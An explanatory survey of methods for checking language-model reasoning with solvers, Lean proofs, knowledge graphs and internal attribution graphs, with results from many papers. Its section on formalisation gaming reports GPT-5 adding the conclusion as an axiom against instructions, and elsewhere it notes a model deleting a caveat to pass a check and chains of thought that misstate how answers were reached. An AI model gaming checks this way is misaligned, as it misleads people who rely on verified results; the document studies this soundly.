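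The conclusion is still true because it follows from h1, h2, h3 and h5. A prover that receives only the premises and the conclusion will therefore find a valid proof without checking step 3. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the locality problem. A proof that a leads to c doesn't show that an argument's steps from a to b and from b to c are correct, so a system that checks arguments has to check each step separately.

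### From a model's verdict to a solver's

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this using a language model instead of a solver. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they had the model write its reasoning as numbered steps and list the premises for each. To check a step, they gave the model only that step and its premises and asked for a "yes" or "no". For step 3 above, the model would see only step 2, h4 and the claim that Misty is a fish. Removing everything else makes an error easier to notice, but the model is still checking its own work and may accept the same bad inference it made when writing the step.

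*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks each reasoning step with Z3, a solver that handles numbers and functions as well as true-or-false variables. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first translates the step into logic. Ordinary reasoning leaves many premises unstated, so if a step doesn't follow, the model proposes some from the source text or from common sense. VeriCoT discards any that contradict what it has already established, and Z3 checks the step again.

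In one example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the step to be checked is that he is at most 18 in 2023. The model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, and the step passes. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction if the step had been "at most 15". That seems to be a mistake, because the premise sets only an upper limit. If Charlie were ten, the premise and the altered step would both be true, so the solver could only report that the step doesn't follow. To refute the step, the solver would also need the premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the year of birth minus one.

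The experiments used logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about tax law (SARA). A reasoning chain passed only if every step passed. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Questions | Chains that passed | All answers correct | Correct if chain passed | Correct if chain failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (400) | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
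| Biomedical (340) | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| Tax law (367) | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

Passing the check is good evidence of a correct answer on the puzzles but adds little on the other questions. About 86 biomedical chains passed, and only two or three more of their answers were correct than would be expected if passing were unrelated to correctness. Failing the check there is almost no evidence of a wrong answer, since about four in five of the failed chains also led to correct answers.

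VeriCoT still passed far more chains than the methods it was compared with, the best of which passed 14.8% on the puzzles, 5.9% on the biomedical questions and 6.8% on tax law. VeriCoT's pass rates depended mostly on the proposed premises, and fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6% without them.

Unsupported steps were the most common reason for failure. In one puzzle, the model generated a step stating that the only animal that eats another is the mouse, which eats the tiger. VeriCoT classified this step as unsupported. The puzzle contains the sentence "The rabbit eats the dog", which refutes the step, but the model had not included that sentence among the premises. Whether VeriCoT classifies a false step as refuted or unsupported can therefore depend on which facts the model translated.

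VeriCoT could not translate some other steps into logic. One tax-law chain included the remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications", and VeriCoT's logic cannot express possibility. After receiving feedback that the remark could not be translated, the model deleted it and the chain passed. The deletion did no harm there, but a model that learns to pass the check this way might also delete caveats that matter.

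Feedback from the solver helped more of the reasoning pass verification but changed accuracy little. After one round of revision, pass rates rose to 60.1% on the puzzles, 33.4% on the biomedical questions and 25.2% on tax law. Accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1% on the puzzles, and rose by 0.6 percentage points on the biomedical questions and 1.4 on tax law.

Feng and colleagues also used the check to choose training examples for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Training on chains that had passed raised its accuracy on the puzzles from 47.5% to 51.1%, while training on randomly chosen chains left it at 47.3%. Even 51.1% is about what someone would score by guessing true or false.

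### Training a model to write checkable steps

VeriCoT translates reasoning that a model has already written. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained a model to write the logical version itself. Under their method, PRoSFI, the model first reasons in ordinary language and then lists its steps in a fixed format. Step 3 of the argument about Misty would look like this:

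```
{ "id": "s3",
  "dependencies": ["s2", "h4"],
  "conclusion": "Fish misty",
  "rule": "Modus Ponens" }
```

A program turns this entry into a small problem, "given s2 and h4, prove Fish misty", and sends it to an automatic prover. The prover has to derive the conclusion itself, so the model doesn't have to write a proof, and a bad step fails even if the model names a valid rule for it. Each step can depend on at most four earlier steps or premises, which limits how much of the argument the prover can fill in by itself.

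Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 logic puzzles. A response earned a reward of 1 if the answer was correct and every step passed, 0.3 if the answer was correct but some step failed, and 0.1 if only the format was correct. For comparison, they trained two more copies of the model, one rewarded for the answer alone and one required to write complete Lean proofs. They tested all three on hard puzzles of the same kind and on a new, more difficult set.

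| Training | Hard: correct answer | Hard: correct answer and valid reasoning | New set: correct answer | New set: correct answer and valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for answer alone | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Before training, the model answered 46.0% of the hard puzzles correctly. Rewarding answers alone roughly doubled that, but most of the reasoning remained invalid. In one response, the model went from "community-oriented" to "not self-centered" to "selfless". A reader might accept this reasoning, but the premises didn't support it. Complete Lean proofs were too difficult for such a small model, which earned the full reward on only 13.8% of the hard puzzles.

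PRoSFI's advantage in valid reasoning is large, but the scores come from another language model, GPT-OSS-120B. The prover's verdicts alone would not be enough to score the reasoning, because the listed steps may leave out part of what was written in ordinary language. The researchers checked the grader by reading ten responses from the answer-only model and ten from PRoSFI, and found its judgements accurate, if slightly too strict. Five of the ten PRoSFI responses still contained an invalid deduction.

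The puzzles also came with every premise already written in logic. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn to reason in checkable steps once someone has formalised the problem, but formalising is usually the hard part outside puzzles.

### A verified theorem with an unverified argument

Mathematical proofs are harder to translate sentence by sentence, because one sentence may introduce an assumption, establish a fact and change what remains to be proved. In *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead translate the state of the proof between sentences, which consists of the current assumptions and the remaining goal. A small model trained for the purpose writes the sequence of states, and DeepSeek-R1 looks for Lean tactics that lead from each state to the next.

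On the miniF2F competition problems, the small model produced an acceptable sequence for 58.6% of problems in one attempt and for 95.5% within five. On a set of 100 problems drawn mostly from Mathlib, the rates were 32% and 53%. A sequence was acceptable if Lean could read it and GPT-4o judged that it matched the written proof, so these figures depend partly on GPT-4o's judgment.

The full system proved 69.2% of 227 miniF2F problems. The best earlier system in the comparison scored 68.7%, a difference of about one problem. DeepSeek-R1 alone proved 37.0%, but with far fewer attempts.

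These successes don't show that the written proofs were correct. When DeepSeek-R1 can't reach the next state, the system lets it prove the current goal any way it can. The researchers also had a model rewrite the proofs beforehand to suit Lean, and for some problems they told the prover to ignore the original argument.

One problem is to prove that amc + am + mc + ac is at most 112 when a, m and c are whole numbers that add up to 12. The written proof uses the fact that this expression equals (a+1)(m+1)(c+1) − 13, which is largest when the three numbers are equal. The Lean proof instead tries every value from 0 to 12 for each number, so Lean would have accepted it even if the written proof had mistakenly said −12. The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but it doesn't help a teacher check the written argument.

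### Lean as evidence about single steps

FaithSieve, whose first author also led the work on chains of states, is designed to find the first wrong step in a written proof or report that there is none. A language model splits the proof into smaller steps without repairing any mistakes, rates how suspicious each one looks, and selects some for closer checking with Lean. In the main test, it selected 1,720 of 5,458 steps (31.5%), and the rest were judged without Lean.

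For each selected step, the model states exactly what must be true for the step to be correct, then translates that into Lean. A filter, also based on a language model, rejects translations that seem to change the assumptions, objects or direction of the claim. FaithSieve then tries to prove the statement, or its negation if the step looks wrong. It records the step as passed, refuted or inconclusive, and a failed search counts only as inconclusive. Finally, the language model combines this evidence with its own review.

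In one proof, a step concluded that a = 4/3 from the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14. FaithSieve refuted the step with a Lean proof that a is not 4/3. The paper's explanation gives the correct value as 4/5, which is also wrong. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a is 8/5. This error doesn't affect the Lean proof, because the statement it proves doesn't involve 4/5.

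The tests used proofs written by GPT-4o, in which doctoral students in mathematics had marked the first error. In the table, a result is exactly right if the system finds the first wrong step or correctly reports that there is none.

| Result | Olympiad: GPT-5.4 alone | Olympiad: FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 | University: GPT-5.4 alone | University: FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 72.3% | 81.4% | 75.0% | 84.5% |
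| Correct proofs rejected | 33 of 153 | 14 of 153 | 22 of 130 | 9 of 130 |
| Wrong proofs accepted | 8 of 197 | 8 of 197 | 4 of 70 | 6 of 70 |

FaithSieve rejected far fewer correct proofs, probably because a Lean proof can show that a suspicious-looking step is valid. It didn't catch more of the wrong proofs.

On the olympiad proofs, Lean's evidence helped only when the steps were small and the translations were strictly filtered. Checking the original long steps instead of the smaller ones reduced the share of exactly right results from 81.4% to 60.9%, and loosening the filter reduced it to 70.9%. Both results are worse than the 72.3% GPT-5.4 achieved without help. Even the normal filter accepted 13 of the 20 unfaithful translations in a human audit. Reviewing the smaller steps in ordinary language, with no formal checking, gave 73.4%.

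FaithSieve also needs a lot of computing. It used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as a single judgement by GPT-5.4. Wang and colleagues tested whether the extra computing alone could explain the gain, using a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 200 solutions to other reasoning problems. FaithSieve was exactly right on 61.0%. A majority vote of 241 separate judgements by the same model used about as much computing and was right on 51.0%. For 90 of the solutions, all 241 judgements were identical, so repetition could not correct the model's errors there.

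### When the written reasoning isn't the real reasoning

The PRoSFI experiment suggests that a model's chain of thought is often not the process that produced its answer. The model rewarded only for its answers got 91% of the hard puzzles right, far more than guessing would achieve, but its written reasoning was invalid in most cases. Some of those chains may have had only small gaps, but in others the model must have reached the correct answer in a way the text didn't show.

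This doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to accept the conclusion, because a valid chain of reasoning from true premises supports its conclusion however it was produced. If a model guesses that Misty has a heart and invents a proof afterwards, the proof is as good as if the model had used it to reach the answer.

A valid proof may not show why the model gave its answer. Suppose a bank's rules allow it to refuse any loan to a person with a low income, but don't require it to. A model could refuse only the low-income applicants from one district and produce a valid proof for each that the rules permit the refusal. Every proof would pass the check without showing that the applicant's district affected the decision.

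A model that starts from its answer can also choose premises that support it. "Every animal with a backbone is a fish" would make step 3 valid, and a solver would accept this false premise unless another premise contradicted it. VeriCoT can check the proposed premises with a language model, which judged 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones acceptable, depending on the dataset. The premises are at least written down, so a reader who knows that one is false can reject it.

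## Experiments: finding errors from graphs of reasoning

A solver can check what follows from the premise "Misty is a cat", but not whether that premise is true. A program can look up simple facts like this in a knowledge graph. Graphs can also provide evidence of errors in reasoning that nobody has translated into logic. Researchers have trained classifiers to predict errors from graphs of how the steps in a written argument depend on one another, or of the calculations inside the model that wrote it. No logical checker confirms these predictions, so their value depends on how often they are right.

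### Looking up a path of facts

Suppose someone asks in which country Misty's owner was born, and a knowledge graph contains these facts:

```
Misty ──owned by──▶ Ana ──born in──▶ Porto ──located in──▶ Portugal
```

*Reasoning on Graphs* (2023) introduced a three-stage method for answering questions from a graph. A language model first proposes a sequence of link types that should lead to the answer, such as "owned by, born in, located in". A program then retrieves the paths in the graph that fit this sequence, and the model answers from those paths.

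The path certifies only that the graph contains all three links, which anyone can confirm. It doesn't show that the stored facts are true or that it answers the question. If the model had proposed "owned by, lives in, located in", the path might have led to France, and the lookup would still have confirmed every link.

An outdated fact can also pass the check. If Ana gave Misty away last week and nobody has updated the graph, the path still supports an answer that is no longer right. A missing fact is easier to notice because it breaks the path, though a broken path doesn't prove the claim false.

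Longer paths are more likely to be missing a fact. If each fact has a 20% chance of being missing, a three-link path is complete only 51% of the time (0.8³), and at 40% this falls to 22%. *Divide by Question, Conquer by Agent* (2025) reports that its system's accuracy fell steadily as more of the paths supporting the answers disappeared. In tests of several types of system, *MissDiag* (2026) found that losing facts next to the answer hurt performance most consistently.

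Newer methods try to work around gaps in the graph. *Leveraging LLM-GNN Integration for Open-World Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) combines a GNN with a language model to predict missing answers. Its benchmark has 1,000 questions whose correct answers the researchers removed from the graph. An earlier method, *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024), did much worse under these conditions and often invented paths. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) tries to recover broken paths. With six language models, it outperformed other methods that had no special training for the task, and its advantage grew as the graph became sparser.

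However, filling a gap weakens the evidence. If the system predicted "born in Porto" itself, the path consists of two stored facts and a guess. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls this problem a "provenance gap", since an added link can be correct even if nothing verifies it. The source of the added fact therefore matters. According to *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025), the system GoG fills in missing facts from the language model's memory, while Graph-RFT searches the web for them. A reader can check a web page, although it may also be wrong.

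### The shape of a written argument

Most steps in a chain of thought aren't facts that a knowledge graph would store. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a GNN could find errors using only the links between steps. They split each chain at words such as "therefore" and "however", which gave about 62 steps per chain for one of their models. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then read the steps in pairs (up to 1,891 pairs for a chain of 62) and labelled each link, for example as an inference, background information or a repetition. The GNN received these labels, their strengths, and each step's position and number of links, but none of the text.

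The GNN's first task was to predict whether each chain led to the right answer on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table compares its accuracy with that of a classifier that used only the chain's length and that of a method from *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025), which arranges the steps in a tree.

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Length only | Tree | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
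| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

Using the graph gave higher accuracy in each case, but further tests on the first model suggest that the shape of the argument contributed little. A simpler network that averaged the same information, without message passing, reached 68.4%. When Banfi and colleagues gave every link the same label, accuracy fell to 66.1%, almost the same as with length alone. The graph's advantage therefore came mostly from the labels, which Llama had chosen after reading the text.

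Jaulmes and Alam (2026), in *LCoT-GV*, found a similar dependence on the text. They trained a graph network on 8,000 chains, half of which led to correct answers. With numbers representing the text of each step, the network predicted correctness with 77% accuracy. With only structural information about each step, such as how many links it had, average accuracy was between 53% and 55% for the three models tested, close to guessing. On programming problems, it was 66% to 70%, but the 2,000 programming chains came from a benchmark with far fewer than 2,000 problems. If chains about the same problem appeared in both the training and test sets, the network may have learned which problems were hard.

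Finding the wrong step was much harder than predicting whether the answer was right. Banfi and colleagues trained another GNN to classify steps, using labels from GPT-5 Mini. It recognised 66.5% of the redundant steps but only 7.9% of those labelled as hallucinated, meaning wrong or unsupported. This is unsurprising, because the steps "7 × 14 = 98" and "7 × 14 = 96" can have the same links, and a GNN without access to the text can't tell them apart. The labels are also uncertain, because the human check covered 95 links between steps but not the judgements about which steps were wrong.

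Methods that have a language model read the steps are more successful at locating the wrong ones. In *Graph of Verification* (2025), the model judges one part of the argument at a time, in an order set by the dependency graph. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) introduced PRO, which tries to separate the step where an error becomes visible from the step where it began, since a later step may be wrong only because it relies on an earlier mistake. The paper tested both methods on school-level word problems from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which human experts marked the first error. Over four sets of results, Graph of Verification accepted 93% to 97% of the correct solutions and found the first error in 68% to 80% of the incorrect ones. PRO accepted 91% to 95% of the correct solutions and found the first error in 68% to 81% of the incorrect ones.

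A graph can also narrow down which steps to test. *HPFA* (2026) uses one to choose suspect steps in a failed attempt, then changes those steps to see what happens. Its success rate was 9.7 percentage points higher with the graph than without it on competition mathematics, and 18.6 points higher on one set of programming problems. As in proof search, a poor suggestion does little harm because a separate test follows.

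### Inside the model

A graph of written steps describes the model's output, which *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes from the model's hidden reasoning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) instead studied the calculations inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as it wrote each step.

Each layer of the model contains a block of calculations that is hard to interpret because thousands of numbers change at once. Zhao and colleagues replaced each block with a *transcoder*, a network trained to imitate the block's output using a dictionary of 131,072 *features*. At most 128 features are active at a time, and some have a recognisable meaning, such as multiplication.

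For each written step, a program starts from the model's prediction at the end of the step and traces which features and input words influenced it most. The result is an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are input words (or parts of words), active features and possible next words, and its links show how strongly one influenced another. The program keeps the parts that account for about 80% of the total influence and summarises them in three groups of numbers:

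- overall statistics, such as the number of active features and the model's confidence in its next word
- how active and influential the features are, and which layers they are in
- the shape of the graph, such as how densely connected it is and how short the path is from input to output

An ordinary classifier, trained on steps labelled correct or incorrect, turns these numbers into an error score. The main measure of performance is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50%. The table also shows how many correct steps the classifier flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones. "Best other" is the best result from ten methods that use the model's output probabilities or raw internal numbers.

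| Task | Wrong steps | AUROC, best other | AUROC, graph | Correct steps flagged, best other | Correct steps flagged, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 0.2% | 58.8% | 75.9% | 88.4% | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.5% | 92.5% | 63.3% | 37.1% |
| School word problems | 6.6% | 62.6% | 70.2% | 86.3% | 79.6% |

The attribution graph gave the best results on every task, but the false-alarm rates were still high. On the arithmetic task, the measurements of the graph's shape were the least important. Leaving them out lowered AUROC from 92.5% to 90.9%, while leaving out the statistics about individual features lowered it to 88.3%.

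The classifier usually did much worse on a task it hadn't trained on:

| Training task | AUROC on true-or-false | AUROC on arithmetic | AUROC on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| School word problems | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |

Two of these results are worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks mostly solved the problem for arithmetic and word problems, but this result doesn't show how the classifier would do on a fourth task. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports a more consistent pattern for models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Graphs for correct answers were deeper and denser than those for wrong answers on each dataset. Zhao and colleagues' results are a reason to test that pattern on other kinds of task before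 relying on it.

Zhao and colleagues also corrected two errors by changing individual features. In one case, the model had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, and answered 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication step, and the researchers traced the flag to an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and ran the model again from that point, it calculated 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147, the correct answer.

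In the other example, the model had to calculate −(5 + 4 × 9) and answered −42. Increasing the activity of a multiplication feature led it to multiply 41 by −1 and give the correct answer, −41. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation because they show that the features affected what the model did next. But two examples can't show how often such repairs work, or whether they would cause new errors if applied automatically.

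The method also takes a lot of computation and needs full access to the model. Zhao and colleagues present it as a tool for studying errors, not as a practical verifier. Labelling the steps was difficult. Human labels matched those of the language model judge on 84% of a sample of about 700 true-or-false and arithmetic steps. For these two kinds of task, the researchers kept only labels that matched a separate programmatic check, but the word problems had no such check.

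### What an error score can be used for

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 steps are wrong. A detector that catches 80% of them finds 40. If it also flags 10% of the 950 correct steps, it produces 95 false alarms. Only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, are right.

In Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic test, only 1.2% of steps were wrong. At that rate, 10,000 steps would contain 120 errors. A threshold that catches 95% of them would flag 114 errors but also about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

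The detector in the first example could still save a reviewer a lot of work. Reading the 135 flagged steps would reveal 40 of the 50 errors, whereas reading 135 steps at random would reveal about seven. The other 865 steps would contain ten errors, so about 1.2% of them would be wrong, compared with 5% of all steps. Even so, if errors occur independently, a 20-step argument with no flags has about a 21% chance of containing at least one error.

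Banfi and colleagues' reasoning graphs couldn't reliably identify wrong steps, but their scores helped choose between answers. A model answered multiple-choice questions five times each, with an average accuracy of 43.2%. Picking the answer whose graph scored highest raised this to 54.5%. The best method without a graph, which combined two other scores, reached 51.6%. Picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 68.3%.

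None of these scores is a certificate, because none is proof that a particular step is right. Anyone who accepts an unflagged step has to trust the classifier, the labels it learned from, and an error rate measured on other examples. That rate may change with the subject or the model. It may also change if developers train a model to avoid flags, since a wrong step that the detector misses would earn the same reward as a correct one.

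## Does the formal text mean what the ordinary text says?

Unlike an error score, a proof that Lean accepts is a certificate, but only of the formal statement. Lean's kernel doesn't check that statement against the original English, so it will accept a valid proof of a mistranslated claim.

### Three statements that go wrong

Lean's arithmetic differs from school arithmetic in a few places, because a Lean function has to return a value for every input of the right type. For natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions don't cause contradictions, but they can change what a statement means.

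Suppose someone wants to show that an account can't be overdrawn, and writes that the balance minus the withdrawal is never below zero:

```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : ℕ) :
    0 ≤ balance - withdrawal :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

The proof uses only the fact that no natural number is below 0. The theorem holds even for a withdrawal of 3 from a balance of 2, so it doesn't rule out any overdraft. With integers (`ℤ`) instead, 2 − 3 would be −1 and the statement would be false, as it should be, because nothing in it limits the withdrawal.

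The convention for division can make a true claim false. In ordinary mathematics, if a fraction is zero, its numerator is zero. A direct translation looks like this:

```
theorem numerator_zero (a b : ℝ) (h : a / b = 0) :
    a = 0 := sorry
```

Nobody can replace this `sorry` with a proof, because Lean defines 2 / 0 as 0, and 2 is not equal to 0. Adding the premise `b ≠ 0` fixes the statement.

Contradictory premises cause a different problem, because any conclusion follows from them. The pattern 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, … repeats every three places, so its smallest period is 3. The premise `hmin` below is an attempt to say that a pattern W has no period smaller than N:

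```
theorem smallest_period (W : ℕ → ℕ) (N : ℕ) (hpos : 0 < N)
    (hmin : ∀ M < N, ¬ ∀ i, W (i + M) = W i) :
    1 + 1 = 3 :=
  (hmin 0 hpos (fun _ => rfl)).elim
```

The author forgot to exclude M = 0. Shifting a pattern by 0 places never changes it, so `hmin` can't be true if N is above 0, and the theorem "proves" that 1 + 1 = 3. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes this kind of mistake in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems.

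### Do models exploit the gap?

A model that has to produce an accepted proof could make its task easier by writing convenient premises. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether models do this. It defines *formalisation gaming* as an unfaithful translation that makes a proof possible when a faithful one would not. The definition depends only on the outcome, so applying it doesn't require knowing what the model intended.

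GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were given 303 logic problems, 203 from the FOLIO dataset and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem has premises in English and a conclusion that may be true, false or, in FOLIO, uncertain. The models had to write the premises as Lean axioms from scratch. Each model attempted every problem three times under each set of instructions, and could revise its code after seeing Lean's error messages.

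In the one-stage design, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. There were three versions of the instructions:

- The model chose the answer itself.
- The model had to prove "true" in one run and "false" in another, or report failure.
- The model had the same task, plus a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and no example of a reported failure.

In the two-stage design, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem without a proof. It then received this text and the original English, and had to add a proof without changing anything else.

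Kim and colleagues looked for three warning signs: a wrong "true" or "false" answer, proofs of both answers to the same problem, and changes to the axioms between stages. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the axioms in the flagged cases with the English premises.

The one-stage design produced little evidence of gaming. When the models could choose, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct. When told to prove the wrong answer, they usually reported failure. The judge found unfaithful axioms in 29 of the 124 wrong answers it classified, 17 of the 49 with the hint and 12 of the 75 without it.

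The other 95 wrong answers need an explanation, because a valid proof from faithful axioms should normally give the right answer. Faults in the datasets may account for some of them. Seven FOLIO problems had contradictory premises, one had a wrong label, and some Multi-LogiEval questions were ambiguous. The judge may also have missed some mistranslations. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and found that it had missed an error in six.

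In the two-stage design, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of its 909 runs (about 12%), despite the instruction not to. In 59 of the 105 cases the judge classified, it stated the conclusion as an axiom, and in 12 it introduced a contradiction. It tended to add axioms after failed proof attempts. DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two runs, but it made mistakes in the first stage, when there was no earlier version to compare against.

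GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 handled one problem differently. One premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise as a fact about a place, couldn't derive the conclusion from it, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a fact about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It noted in its written reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial, but used the translation and correctly answered "true".

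A program can detect every axiom GPT-5 added by comparing the final file with the first-stage version. It can't detect DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, which was already in the first-stage version and which the judge also missed. The low rate of detected gaming is therefore weak evidence that the translations were faithful. The models also weren't trained to maximise accepted proofs in this experiment, and such training might encourage more gaming than a hint does.

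### Errors in the benchmarks

Many of the proof scores in earlier sections come from miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems that people translated into Lean. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) checked them all and corrected more than 300 formal statements. Sixteen were impossible to prove, for example because of a missing bracket, and the paper classified another 81 as "excessively simplified". Some statements left out part of the question or covered only non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers.

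Statements that are impossible to prove lower a prover's score, and simplified ones raise it. In miniF2F, the simplifications had the larger effect. The table shows two provers' results on the 244 test problems, with 32 attempts at each. The competition version also restores the original form of the questions, so a prover may have to find the answer as well as prove it.

| Version of miniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Goedel-Prover-V2 |
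|---|---|---|
| original | 73.4% | 82.0% |
| corrected | 68.1% | 74.2% |
| corrected, competition version | 64.4% | 72.5% |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues used a program to search miniF2F and four other benchmarks for errors. The program looks for risky patterns, such as subtraction of natural numbers, and issues a warning if it can't prove that the risky case never arises. It also looks for counterexamples and contradictory premises.

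It reported 4,833 findings in about 10,000 problems and could prove that 398 of them were real faults. These counts aren't error rates, because the collection included several versions of the same benchmarks and many of the warnings may be harmless. ProverBench alone had 208 of the proven faults. Its files also contained 199 axioms, which a prover could cite without proving them.

The researchers then repaired 20 impossible statements from four datasets. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but after the repairs one solved three and the other solved two. Published scores are hard to compare even without such errors, because at least five versions of miniF2F are in wide use and papers often don't specify which one they used.

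### How accurate are automatic translations?

Published accuracy figures for autoformalisation depend heavily on who or what judges the translations. Ospanov and colleagues tested two specialised systems, Herald and the Kimina autoformaliser, on the original miniF2F test problems. An automatic judge used one model to translate each Lean statement back into English and another to compare the result with the original problem. Lean experts also checked the translations.

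| System | Attempts per problem | Correct according to models | Correct according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | up to 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | up to 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

The automatic judge was stricter than the experts with one translation attempt, but far more lenient with 128. One likely reason is that more attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it approved 3% of bad translations, and its errors were independent, it would approve at least one of 128 bad translations about 98% of the time. The comparison at 128 attempts may also overstate the judge's leniency, because the experts checked only the first translation that Lean could read.

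Errors in the English text can also make a complete system look better than it is. Using the Kimina autoformaliser and a Goedel prover, Ospanov and colleagues obtained accepted proofs for 77.5% of the original test problems. The figure fell to 49.2% when they did not count proofs of oversimplified problems. On the corrected benchmark, the same rule lowered the figure only from 74.2% to 69.7%, so much of the original drop came from miniF2F itself.

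For the main results in *StepFun-Formalizer*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted a translation as correct if a simple automatic search in Lean could derive it from a reference statement and derive the reference from it. This check used neither human judges nor a language model. With one attempt per problem, their larger model scored 40.5% on FormalMATH-Lite, 26.7% on ProverBench and 6.9% on CombiBench, compared with 35.1%, 13.3% and 2.6% for the Kimina autoformaliser.

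These scores probably understate how many translations were faithful, because the search can miss an equivalence that is difficult to prove. All three test sets also come from benchmarks in which Ammanamanchi and colleagues found faults, so a faithful translation could fail because its reference statement is wrong. The results date from 2025, and newer systems may be considerably better.

A larger project from spring 2026 ran into similar trouble. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that Meta announced it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. The project relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but a Lean user who examined them wrote that he couldn't find one without a fatal error. His comment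 covers only that book, so it doesn't give an error rate for the whole project.

### A theorem about perfect translation

Bastounis and colleagues also claim that guaranteed faithful autoformalisation is harder than the halting problem. Their argument starts from an imaginary textbook. The book gives a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines m as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

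```
p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0
```

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. It then defines r = 1/(m + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The identity is trivial, but r exists only if m does. If the equation has a solution for every n, the book's definition refers to nothing. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a faithful translator must then refuse to translate the passage. They prove that if k is at least 9, no program can determine for every such polynomial whether m exists, even if it could solve the halting problem.

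They measure difficulty by the number of nested limits a program needs. The halting problem needs one limit. A program can answer "runs forever" until it sees the program it is checking stop, then change its answer to "stops". It always ends up with the right answer, though nobody can know in general when that answer is final. Deciding whether m exists needs two limits. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition produces problems that need any higher number of limits, so no fixed number is enough for all of them.

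The theorem about m doesn't depend on how anyone defines translation. The conclusion about autoformalisation also assumes that the translator always finishes, with either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none exists, and that a passage whose definition refers to nothing has no faithful translation.

The result does not apply without the first assumption. A translator that can decline to translate a passage could be faithful whenever it does translate, although it would leave some good passages untranslated.

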